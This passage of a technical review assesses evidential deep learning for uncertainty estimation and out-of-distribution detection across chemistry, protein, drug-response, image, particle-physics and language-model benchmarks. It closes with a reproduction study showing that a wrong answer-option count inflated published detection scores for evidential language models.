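The cubic curve may suit this mechanism unusually well. An untrained network outputs values near zero, so its initial error is about 64 at x = 4 but close to the noise level at x = 1. The largest errors therefore lie at the edges of the data, next to the region where uncertainty should rise. Learning speed would help less on a curve that is flat at the edges and steep in the middle.

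The aleatoric estimate was too low even within the training range. It peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues proposed using that width as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty.

Another test used a flat line with one narrow pulse in the middle, which the network could not fit. The noise variance was 100 times greater to the right of the pulse than to the left. Epistemic uncertainty should have peaked symmetrically at the pulse, but the original regulariser produced a lopsided peak because noise also increases the error. Dividing the error by the predicted width made the peak symmetric.

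On the indoor depth data, the original epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, and the proposed replacement, 1/√ν, was less useful for finding errors. Meinert and colleagues then removed the evidential part and trained the network to predict only the mean and variance of a normal distribution. They used the predicted standard deviation as the OOD score. This score also separated the indoor images from ApolloScape, and it did so better after 45,000 training steps than after 26,000, even though its calibration had become worse.

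The original OOD result therefore does not require a second-order distribution. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the predicted width far exceeds the true noise wherever the network fits badly, so when the noise is small, a large width can indicate epistemic uncertainty. This real-data evidence comes from a single pair of datasets, and they compared score distributions instead of reporting AUROC. They call the method "a heuristic rather than an exact uncertainty quantification", but consider it valuable where high uncertainty only triggers a human check, so its exact value does not matter.

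### Interatomic potentials

A neural-network interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, which lets chemists simulate the atoms' motion much faster than with quantum-mechanical calculations. During a simulation, the atoms may drift into arrangements unlike those in the training data, where wrong force predictions can make the simulation collapse. The training labels come from deterministic calculations and contain almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty should be epistemic.

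Most tests in this field measure whether uncertainty rises with error, usually using Spearman's rank correlation. This differs from testing OOD detection, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar structure or wrong about a familiar one.

Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, compared ensembles with three single-network methods: evidential regression, a network that predicts a mean and a variance, and a Gaussian mixture model (a type of density estimate) fitted to the network's features. On small organic molecules, with test structures from the same simulations as the training data, evidential regression did best on three of four measures. However, its uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude because training drove its parameters towards their lower limits,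 much as the analysis by Meinert and colleagues would suggest for ν.

Evidential regression lost its advantage on unfamiliar structures. For ammonia, Tan and colleagues trained on 78 low-energy shapes and tested on shapes with energies up to 20 times higher. The ensemble and the mixture model did better than evidential regression on all four measures in this test. On silica glass, every method ranked errors fairly well, but evidential regression was arguably the weakest.

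They then searched for silica structures with high uncertainty, added them to the training data and retrained. After one round, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer, but the evidential network's did not improve. The evidential search had mostly found structures with unusually low energies instead of the high-energy ones that make simulations unstable. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimates, because ensembles also predict forces more accurately, which itself helps to stabilise simulations.

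Chemical reactions are a harder case because bonds break and form. Vazquez-Salazar, Käser and Meuwly (2025), in *Outlier-detection for reactive machine learned potential energy surfaces*, tested ensembles of three and six networks, a Gaussian mixture model and three versions of evidential regression on a hydrogen-transfer reaction. Ensembles were best at finding structures with large errors, followed by the mixture model. All three evidential versions were overconfident, with typical variances well below the squared errors. One gave nearly every structure almost the same uncertainty. Rescaling could correct the overconfidence, but it could not help rank structures whose scores hardly differ. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues suggest that the extra loss terms for forces and electric dipoles may have acted as regularisers.

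Developers of evidential potentials report better results. *Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2024) reports that its method, eIP, consistently outperformed other uncertainty methods across several datasets. But in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues tested eIP on liquid water and found that its 95% intervals contained only 65% of the true values. Their own method predicts a full covariance matrix for each force, and this matrix rotates correctly with the molecule.

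On water, this newer method had a calibration error of 0.114, compared with 0.256 for a recalibrated ensemble of five networks. Its epistemic uncertainty also had a higher rank correlation with the error, 0.78 against 0.61. The ensemble predicted forces more accurately. It also had a slightly better energy score, a measure of the whole predicted distribution, although Wang and colleagues state in their text that their method had the best score.

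Their OOD test used silica glass, with training structures from slow, low-temperature simulations and test structures from faster deformation at higher temperatures.

| Method | Rank correlation with error | Average force error | Time per atom (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, full covariance | 0.775 | 1.559 | 0.053 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.790 | 1.059 | 0.242 |

The evidential network ranked errors almost as well as the ensemble with less than a quarter of the computation, but its force errors were 47% larger. All the test structures were OOD, so the correlation measures how well each method ranks errors within shifted data, not how well it distinguishes shifted data from familiar data.

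This method still has the redundancy that Meinert and colleagues identified, because the parameter that divides the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts affects the likelihood only in combination with the predicted covariance. Good ranking therefore does not require the data to determine this division. If the parameter varies little between inputs, the epistemic score is nearly proportional to the total variance, which the data constrain.

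### Molecules, proteins and drug responses

In *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) trained an evidential network and an ensemble of eight ordinary networks on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules. The evidential network estimated much more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, although the labels are practically free of noise. Garain and colleagues attribute this to the overparameterised loss. Under the formulas above, ν must have been mostly greater than 1. The networks of Tan and colleagues had ν close to zero on similarly noiseless labels, and the likelihood permits both results.

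Garain and colleagues advise using only the total variance and recalibrating it on held-out data. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.00 for the evidential network and from 0.27 to 0.01 for the ensemble. The evidential network was then better than the ensemble at selecting reliable predictions. The training and test molecules came from the same collection, so these results do not cover OOD inputs. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also favours evidential uncertainty over five-network ensembles, although the ensembles were considerably more accurate on large, smooth datasets. The evidential intervals were still far too narrow, and on the smooth datasets, intervals meant to cover 90% of true values covered between 41% and 81%.

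Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, compared seven methods on eight protein tasks with varying amounts of shift, from random splits to test proteins that differed greatly from the training set. With little or moderate shift, evidential regression and networks that predict a mean and variance usually ranked errors best. On the most difficult tasks, the rank correlation was near zero for most methods. Ensembles were often among the most accurate neural networks but also among the worst calibrated.

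In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026) measured OOD detection directly, using AUROC, as well as error ranking. They trained seven kinds of model to use a cancer cell line's gene activity and a drug's structure to predict how strongly the drug affects the cells. On familiar data, keeping only the 10% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty cut the evidential network's mean squared error from 0.255 to 0.089. The same filter cut the error from 0.235 to 0.084 for an ensemble of ten networks that each predict a mean and variance.

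Iversen and colleagues tested OOD detection by adding artificial offsets to the inputs and by applying models trained on one drug-screening dataset to two others. They conclude that evidential regression "failed to detect distribution shifts", possibly because it is sensitive to its settings. On the real datasets, however, they report that every model flagged samples from leukaemia patients, and that all except the single network predicting a mean and variance detected a change in the technology for measuring gene activity. The negative conclusion may refer to the artificial offsets, to which the ensemble's epistemic component and a Bayesian linear model responded most strongly. Detection was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6, when both datasets used the same gene measurements and differed only biologically.

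The Bayesian linear model scored only 0.03 for ranking errors, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, but it was among the most sensitive to artificial shifts. The single network that predicts a mean and variance scored 0.51 but did not detect the change in measurement technology. Evidential regression's score of 0.48 for ranking errors on familiar data is therefore not evidence that it can detect OOD inputs.

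## Benchmark comparisons with ensembles and plain classifiers

In 2026, Hofman and colleagues used their probly software to run the same tests on more than twenty methods, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the in-distribution data. On both datasets, standard EDL and PostNet were worse on average at detecting out-of-distribution images than a plain classifier, which has no second-order output.

### Results of the probly benchmark

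The ImageNet tests used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, which started from publicly available weights and trained for 20 more passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 passes. Each result is an average over three runs. Each method used the epistemic score from its original paper, which was vacuity for standard EDL and PostNet, and mutual information for a deep ensemble of ten networks. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, but this could not affect the AUROC because the number of classes was the same for every image within a test.

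For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from categories outside the usual thousand, chosen because they are easily confused with ImageNet's own. NINCO has 5,879 images, which its makers inspected individually to make sure none showed an ImageNet category. The far-OOD sets were Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD sets were MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, a set of scene images.

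The table includes four methods besides the plain classifier, the deep ensemble and the evidential networks. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's logits by a single number fitted on held-out familiar data. The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a credal set. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a density model to the features of one trained classifier. A sub-ensemble is one shared network with ten separate output layers.

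| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Standard EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
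| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| NatPN | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, EDL misranked 26.5% of random pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, compared with 22.3% for the plain classifier and 21.7% for the ensemble. The gap of 4.2 percentage points between EDL and the plain classifier is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for each of the three methods. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, EDL trailed the plain classifier by 2.2 points, the same as the standard deviation of its three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

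Ensembles took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with about 3 hours for a single network. One of the main arguments for EDL has always been that it needs little computation, but a plain classifier needs just as little. Temperature scaling adds very little computation, and on ImageNet's near-OOD sets it scored slightly higher than the ensemble.

PostNet was barely better than chance on ImageNet. Its encoder had to compress a thousand classes into 16 features, and each class needed its own density model. Feature collapse is a plausible cause, but an AUROC cannot confirm it. DDU also relies on feature densities, but fits them after training the classifier. It beat the ensemble on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets but fell well below the plain classifier on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, so fitting the density separately does not guarantee good detection.

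Hofman and colleagues interpret the evidential results as support for recent doubts that these networks represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. But the plain classifier outscored EDL without representing epistemic uncertainty at all. A low AUROC means that a score separates these particular images poorly, which is a practical reason to avoid using it as a detector but weak evidence about what the score represents.

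### Scores at and below one half

NatPN's AUROC of 0.220 on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets is well below chance, so its score does help separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, but it tends to rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.780 on the far-OOD sets and 0.744 on the near-OOD set. A user could not safely do this in practice, because they would need OOD examples to discover the reversal, and another kind of unfamiliar input might not show it.

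A density-based method could produce a reversal for several reasons. NatPN's density model may give high density to visually simple images, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for models of raw pixels. The encoder may also map unfamiliar images closer to the peak of the density than many familiar ones. A coding error is also possible, although Shen and colleagues found a similar reversal for NatPN.

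NatPN also did badly at selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is uncertain. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all rates of refusal, was 0.888, compared with 0.993 for the plain classifier. Either its predictions were less accurate or its uncertainty score was worse at ranking errors above correct predictions, and either would suggest that its problems were not limited to OOD inputs.

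The sub-ensemble failed on CIFAR-10 in a different way. Its AUROC was about 0.5, so its score was almost no better than chance at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Its ten members shared the same features and differed only in their output layers. Fitting a linear output layer to fixed features with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training tends to bring the layers to nearly the same solution whatever their starting weights. The layers then make similar predictions on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. The sub-ensemble still did well at selective prediction, scoring 0.994, because that test used total uncertainty, which can be high even when the layers agree.

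The sub-ensemble's failure shows that non-evidential methods can also fail at detection. Any method that represents uncertainty through disagreement among its members needs those members to disagree.

### Different scores for the same networks

A second-order distribution can be summarised in many ways. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of epistemic scores from the loss that a learner could avoid by knowing the true class probabilities:

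epistemic uncertainty = E_Q[L(m, p) − L(p, p)].

Here Q is the second-order distribution, m is its mean, and L(m, p) is the expected loss from predicting m when the labels follow p. This formula gives mutual information with the log loss, and the average squared distance between p and m with the squared error. With the zero-one loss, which counts only mistakes in the top class, it gives the expected gain in accuracy from learning p.

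Suppose two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Their mean is (0.75, 0.25), the mutual information is 0.063 nats and the squared-error score is 0.045. The zero-one score is 0 because both networks give the first class the higher probability. An ensemble's members usually agree on the top class, even for many unfamiliar images, so the zero-one score is 0 for large numbers of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

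The probly benchmark shows this effect by comparing the three scores on identical networks. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.901 with mutual information, 0.893 with squared error and 0.799 with the zero-one score. For dropout, the figures were 0.838, 0.816 and 0.608. Switching the ensemble from mutual information to the zero-one score lowered its AUROC by 0.102, more than twice its lead over EDL on the same images. On ImageNet, with NINCO as the OOD set, the ensemble also had a lower AUROC with squared error (0.787) than with mutual information (0.849).

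These tests cover only methods that produce a set of sampled predictions, which excludes EDL, PostNet and NatPN. They therefore do not show whether another score would have improved the evidential results. Mutual information and vacuity are closely related for large S, so swapping them would probably change little for EDL.

The credal wrapper is an even clearer case because it reuses the deep ensemble's ten trained networks without further training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probabilities the networks predict, and its credal set includes every distribution within those limits. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which is 0.348 nats for the two networks in the example. On CIFAR-10, switching to this score raised the ensemble's near-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 and its far-OOD AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952.

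Three credal methods built from ten networks were at or near the top on both datasets. One of them uses the same networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead over the ensemble must come entirely from how it scores inputs. But a credal set does not ensure good detection, since one method that builds the set around a single network scored only 0.644 on ImageNet's near-OOD sets and 0.616 on CIFAR-10's.

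### Unknown jets and ambiguous jets

Results from particle physics are more favourable to EDL on one task and mixed on another. In *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*, Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify jets, the sprays of particles that quarks, gluons and heavier particles produce in a collider. Their JetNet dataset contains 880,000 simulated jets from light quarks, gluons, top quarks, W bosons and Z bosons.

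They first tested whether uncertainty could pick out jets that the network had misclassified. EDL reached an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.772 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.743 for dropout. This version of EDL classified 77.6% of jets correctly, compared with 80.6% for the ensemble. A version with a weaker penalty classified 80.1% correctly and still had an AUROC of 0.814. The ensemble and dropout each took ten times as long as EDL to produce an uncertainty estimate.

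For the OOD tests, Khot and colleagues left one or more kinds of jet out of the training data and mixed them into the test data. They varied the weight of EDL's penalty on evidence for wrong classes and also tested EDL with no penalty. The table shows AUROC. In each row, the column for EDL with a penalty gives the best AUROC from seven settings.

| Jets left out of training | EDL, no penalty | EDL, best with penalty | Ensemble | Dropout |
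|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.380 | 0.756 | 0.766 | 0.656 |
| W and Z bosons | 0.824 | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| Top quarks, W and Z bosons | 0.386 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.693 |

With a penalty, EDL did not beat the ensemble in any row, even when the best setting was picked from the test results. The comparison in the last row is doubtful because the ensemble's accuracy and AUROC match those in the row above to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The error is probably in the last row, since the repeated accuracy, 82.4%, is close to the single networks' accuracy with only W and Z bosons left out.

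EDL had trouble with OOD detection because it also assigned high uncertainty to many familiar jets. The network often confused light-quark and gluon jets, which look very similar. Khot and colleagues concluded that EDL's uncertainty does not distinguish ambiguous jets from unknown ones, which agrees with the calculation from standard EDL's loss. High uncertainty on ambiguous jets also helps EDL find misclassified jets, because ambiguous jets are often misclassified. Good results on one task may therefore mean worse results on the other.

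The results without a penalty are harder to explain. Khot and colleagues note that all the uncertainties in the W and Z test were then close to zero, and they regard the differences as noisy. But random noise in individual scores would give an AUROC near 0.5 on a large test set, not 0.38 or 0.82. Differences in mass might explain these values. W and Z bosons are heavier than light quarks and lighter than top quarks, both of which are in the training set for that test. Top quarks are heavier than anything in the training set for the top quark test. If evidence keeps growing with mass, as the argument about distant inputs would allow, a network would be most confident about the heaviest jets. Three results from one dataset are too few to confirm this.

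The choice of score mattered here too. Khot and colleagues also tried the sum of the standard deviations of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. Without a penalty, this score raised the AUROC from 0.380 to 0.511 for top quarks and from 0.386 to 0.614 for all three heavy particles, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.753 for W and Z bosons. With a penalty, the two scores usually gave almost the same results.

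### Distances between features

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) included EDL as a baseline in a comparison centred on feature distances. All the networks used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were SVHN house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The EDL network used a logarithmic data term and vacuity as its score.

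| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 87.1% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of five | 95.3% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| EDL | 82.0% | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 |
| Ray's detector | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

EDL had a lower AUROC than the plain classifier and the ensemble on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but a higher one than both on noise. The networks were not equally well trained. The five-member ensemble was eight percentage points more accurate than the plain classifier, a larger gain than ensembling normally gives, so the plain classifier probably stopped training too early. EDL was less accurate still, so its lower AUROC may partly reflect poorly learned features rather than a poor uncertainty score. Most of the baselines were also run only once.

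Ray's detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, which accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction. A small network combines this distance with two other scores. The network was trained on SVHN and noise images, so two of the three test sets were of the same kind as its training data, although the individual SVHN images were different. On CIFAR-100, the fairest of the three tests, the detector led the ensemble by 0.030.

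Ray also tested center loss, a training term that pulls the features of each class towards their centre. Removing it raised the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948, and Ray concluded that tight clusters make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. This would fit the concern about feature collapse, but the comparison used one random seed. Across five seeds, the AUROC with center loss ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

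The comparison between training with and without SVHN images was also inconclusive. Ray writes that leaving them out reduced the AUROC on SVHN, but in the results table it rose slightly, from 0.916 to 0.922. Both versions used center loss and a single seed.

### Effects of training settings and the choice of shift

EDL differs from a plain classifier in its loss, its output function and its score, so its rank in the probly table cannot be attributed to any one of them. The results also depend on settings such as the penalty weight. The benchmark's final weight was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, and in the jet experiments, changing the penalty weight alone moved EDL's AUROC from 0.380 to 0.756.

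Another of the benchmark's tests suggests that its EDL settings did not suit every task. The test used active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses which examples to have labelled and then trains on them. On a dataset of 26 handwritten letters, EDL's accuracy averaged only 17.7% over the rounds, while a plain network given randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. Poor choices of examples could not plausibly explain so large a gap. The EDL network had evidently learned very little, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with its training than of a weakness in vacuity as a measure of ignorance.

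Reported results for even a standard baseline can vary considerably between studies. Hofman and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.872 for a ResNet-18 ensemble, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SVHN as the out-of-distribution data and mutual information as the score. The probly benchmark, whose authors include all three of them, reports 0.948 for the same setup. The difference of 0.076 is larger than most gaps between methods in the CIFAR-10 results, and larger than many gains that a new EDL variant might claim over a baseline.

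In their 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues also object more generally to AUROC as a measure of uncertainty. Selective prediction has a fixed goal, and they prove that the best strategy is to answer the inputs with the lowest expected loss first. In OOD detection, the goal depends on which unfamiliar inputs the test designer includes, since new classes, changes in appearance and artificial noise differ from the training data in different ways. AUROC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the kind of shift, so the success of mutual information in their own tests may not extend to other shifts.

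The ImageNet results support this objection. The deep ensemble had a higher AUROC on NINCO, a near-OOD set (0.849), than on two far-OOD sets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). Its near-OOD average was lower than its far-OOD average only because it scored 0.717 on SSB-hard. Replacing SSB-hard with another set like NINCO could have made near-OOD detection look easier than far-OOD detection.

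The ranking of the methods can also change with the type of out-of-distribution data. EDL beat the ensemble on random noise in Ray's tests but lost to it on new classes, and EDL without a penalty was the best method for W and Z bosons but the worst for top quarks. These benchmarks mostly use new objects, digits, textures and scenes, so the operator of a factory camera whose lens slowly clouds over would have to test the detectors on clouded images to learn which one works best.

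## A reproduction study of evidential language models

In 2026, McNamara reran a published OOD test of evidential language models and found that most of the apparent detection came from scoring the unfamiliar questions with one option too many. The extra option affects the result because vacuity depends on the number of outputs as well as on the evidence. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs for every image, but a language model that answers multiple-choice questions may have four outputs for one question and five for the next.

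### Answer letters as classes

A language model outputs a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) turned such models into evidential classifiers. The prompt contains a question with lettered options and ends where the answer letter should come. The classifier uses only the logits for A, B, C and D, which softplus converts into evidence for a Dirichlet distribution over the four letters.

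Training starts from an existing model such as Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves these weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. For the OOD tests, Li and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of four-option grade-school science questions.

Models trained this way on small datasets tend to be overconfident, and standard EDL sets no limit on the evidence for the correct option. Li and colleagues proposed a variant, IB-EDL, with an information bottleneck, a training term that pushes a network to discard information it does not need for predicting the label. A second output layer predicts a standard deviation σ_j for each option, alongside the usual logit μ_j. The method draws 20 noisy logits per option from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, converts them to evidence, and trains on the average squared-error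 loss plus

(β/2) Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 2 ln σ_j).

This is β times the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, up to a constant. The squared-logit term penalizes large evidence, and the logarithmic term keeps the noise from shrinking to zero.

The extra term gives the evidence a finite target. Li and colleagues used a β of 0.00001 for Llama3-8B on OBQA. With that β, the loss on a four-option question with a certain answer is lowest when S is about 44, if we ignore the noise. The model's confidence is then 41/44, or 0.93, close to its accuracy of 0.89. Li and colleagues chose β by grid search, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from tuning this target. The target still doesn't depend on the number of training questions.

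In the published tests, IB-EDL had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 2.3% on OBQA, compared with 8.3% for standard EDL and 10.5% for plain fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same for all three, and IB-EDL added less than 2% to the computation.

The OOD questions came from ARC-Challenge (ARC-C) and ARC-Easy (ARC-E), two sets of grade-school science questions, and from CommonsenseQA (CSQA). With vacuity as the score, IB-EDL had AUROCs of 0.926 on ARC-C, 0.948 on ARC-E and 0.855 on CSQA, while standard EDL had 0.790, 0.748 and 0.776. A plainly fine-tuned model, scored by its highest probability, had 0.631, 0.581 and 0.644. IB-EDL's result on ARC-E is surprising because ARC-E and OBQA are both grade-school science tests.

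### The extra option

McNamara came close to the published figures with the released code, but not with an independent implementation. The difference came from the released data-loading code, which set the number of labels to five instead of four for both ARC sets. For every ARC question, the program therefore also read the logit for the letter E, added a fifth parameter to S, and divided five by the result. It correctly used four labels for OBQA.

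The following example shows what an extra option does to a question with parameters (17, 1, 1, 1), for which S is 20.

| Scoring | S | Vacuity | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.85 |
| K changed to five, same S | 20 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Fifth option with no evidence | 21 | 5/21 = 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Fifth option with 4 units of evidence | 25 | 5/25 = 0.20 | 0.68 |

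In the second row, vacuity rises by a quarter although the model and its evidence are the same. The released code worked more like the third row, because the letter E also contributed to S. Vacuity stays at 0.20 only if the fifth parameter equals the average of the other four, which here is 5, and an option that isn't in the question will rarely receive that much evidence. The highest probability, which Li and colleagues used as a second score, falls whenever the extra option is included in S.

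McNamara states two propositions about how K affects AUROC. If K grows by the same amount for familiar and unfamiliar questions, every vacuity is multiplied by the same number, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. If K grows only for the unfamiliar questions, only their vacuities are rescaled, so the ranking can change without any change in the evidence.

A 25% rescaling has a large effect when the values of S are close together. With K wrongly set to five, an unfamiliar question with S = 20 ranks as more uncertain than any familiar question with S above 16. If S were 20 for every question in both datasets, using the wrong count would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

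An earlier version of McNamara's study tested the effect of the number of answer options on fixed predictions from standard EDL, with OBQA as the familiar set and ARC-C as the unfamiliar one. McNamara appended options with zero evidence and recomputed the scores without retraining. With four options per question in both sets, the AUROC was 0.570. Adding one option to the ARC-C questions raised it to 0.842, and adding four raised it to 0.922. When the OBQA questions also received the extra options, the AUROC stayed at 0.570.

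### Corrected results

The next table gives AUROCs from the released code, before and after McNamara corrected the number of options. The score is vacuity and the model is Llama3-8B, trained on OBQA. MMLU Math consists of high-school and college mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

| Unfamiliar questions | Standard EDL, five options | Standard EDL, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
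|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-E | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| CSQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU Math | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

With the correct count, both methods are close to guessing on ARC-E, and their AUROCs are similar to the 0.581 that Li and colleagues reported for plain fine-tuning. The published MMLU Math test did not contain the error, and McNamara added the five-option figures for that set only to show the error's effect.

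Standard EDL's 0.918 on MMLU Math shows that vacuity can separate some questions from the training set. But those questions are both harder and less familiar, and the test does not show which property raised the vacuity. The ARC results suggest that difficulty matters. Li and colleagues' IB-EDL model answered 88% of ARC-E questions correctly and 78% of ARC-C questions, and both methods have a higher corrected AUROC on ARC-C. This agrees with the link between vacuity and misclassification that Davies and colleagues found in smaller networks.

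Vacuity had no clear advantage over the highest probability either. On MMLU Math, the two scores gave standard EDL almost the same AUROC, 0.918 and 0.912, but for IB-EDL the highest probability was better, at 0.914 compared with 0.865. This may be because hard questions divide the evidence between several options, and vacuity ignores how the evidence is divided. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which presents a method for converting trained models into evidential ones, reports that multiplying the logits by a single number is often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters. The paper suggests that this may reflect limitations in how evidential models are trained.

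McNamara's own implementation led to the same conclusion on ARC. With four options, standard EDL scored 0.581 on ARC-C and 0.494 on ARC-E, while IB-EDL scored 0.631 and 0.545. McNamara put the padding, the filler that makes questions in a batch equally long, at the start. If it comes at the end, code that always reads the last position can take its logits from the filler instead of from the place where the answer belongs.

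McNamara also ran the test with Qwen3.5-9B in place of Llama. The corrected AUROC on ARC-E was 0.376 for standard EDL and 0.406 for IB-EDL, both below chance, so the models usually assigned more evidence to these supposedly unfamiliar questions than to OBQA's own test questions. Wrongly setting K to five raised IB-EDL's AUROC on the same predictions to 0.985, so the error can make a score that ranks questions in the wrong order look almost perfect.

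Rescoring fixed predictions always gives the same answer, so McNamara argues that repeated training runs are unnecessary. One run is enough to measure the error's effect on a given model, but not to establish how well the methods detect unfamiliar questions. With the independent implementation, IB-EDL's corrected AUROC on MMLU Math was 0.804 in the study's earlier version and 0.723 in the revised one. The low ARC results are more reliable because they appear in both versions, with both implementations and both models.

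### Comparisons within one paper

The wrong setting also appears outside IB-EDL. McNamara traces its spread through shared code, including that of Laplace-LoRA and C-LoRA, which also estimate uncertainty in models trained with LoRA. Researchers often reuse one another's dataset code. An unnecessary fifth output causes little trouble when every question in a test has it, but it becomes a serious error when a test compares questions with five outputs to questions with four.

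Correcting the count changes the gaps between methods and can reverse their order, although McNamara says that comparisons within one paper are unaffected because the same wrong count applies to every method. The ranking on ARC mostly holds. IB-EDL still leads standard EDL there, but its AUROC lead shrinks from 0.101 to 0.069 on ARC-C and from 0.106 to 0.050 on ARC-E. On CSQA and MMLU Math, it goes from leading to trailing by 0.053. The shared error does not shift every AUROC equally, because the same change in K has a larger effect on a method whose values of S lie closer together.

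Comparisons between evidential and ordinary models are more doubtful. An ordinary softmax can give the letter E so little probability that including it hardly matters. If E's logit is ten below the largest one, the highest probability changes by less than 0.0001. A Dirichlet parameter is at least 1, so an extra option always takes a noticeable share when S is around 20. The error may therefore have favoured the evidential methods. The published results fit this, as IB-EDL led plain fine-tuning by 0.37 on ARC-E, where the count was wrong, and by only 0.02 on MMLU Math, where it was right.

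McNamara does not dispute the calibration results, which do not depend on a comparison between two datasets. With the released code, IB-EDL had a calibration error of 3.1% on OBQA, compared with 4.3% for standard EDL. The independent implementation gave 2.8% and 4.1%. IB-EDL was better calibrated in both cases, but by much less than in the original paper.

### Unfamiliar questions with familiar letters

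CSQA is a harder case because its questions actually have five options. Setting K to five is correct, but the scores are still not comparable with those for four-option questions. McNamara removed option E and the questions whose correct answer was E, about a fifth of the set. The AUROC then fell from 0.873 to 0.650 for standard EDL and from 0.941 to 0.597 for IB-EDL. Because the removal changed the test, these lower scores aren't simply the true values for CSQA. Still, a program could separate the original CSQA from OBQA perfectly just by counting the options, so an AUROC of 0.941 is not evidence that IB-EDL detects more than that difference.

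Dividing a score by its maximum does not solve the problem. The entropy of the mean prediction is at most ln K, so McNamara also tested entropy divided by this limit. With this score, IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-C in the released code still fell from 0.914 to 0.675 after the correction, because the extra option had changed the probabilities themselves.

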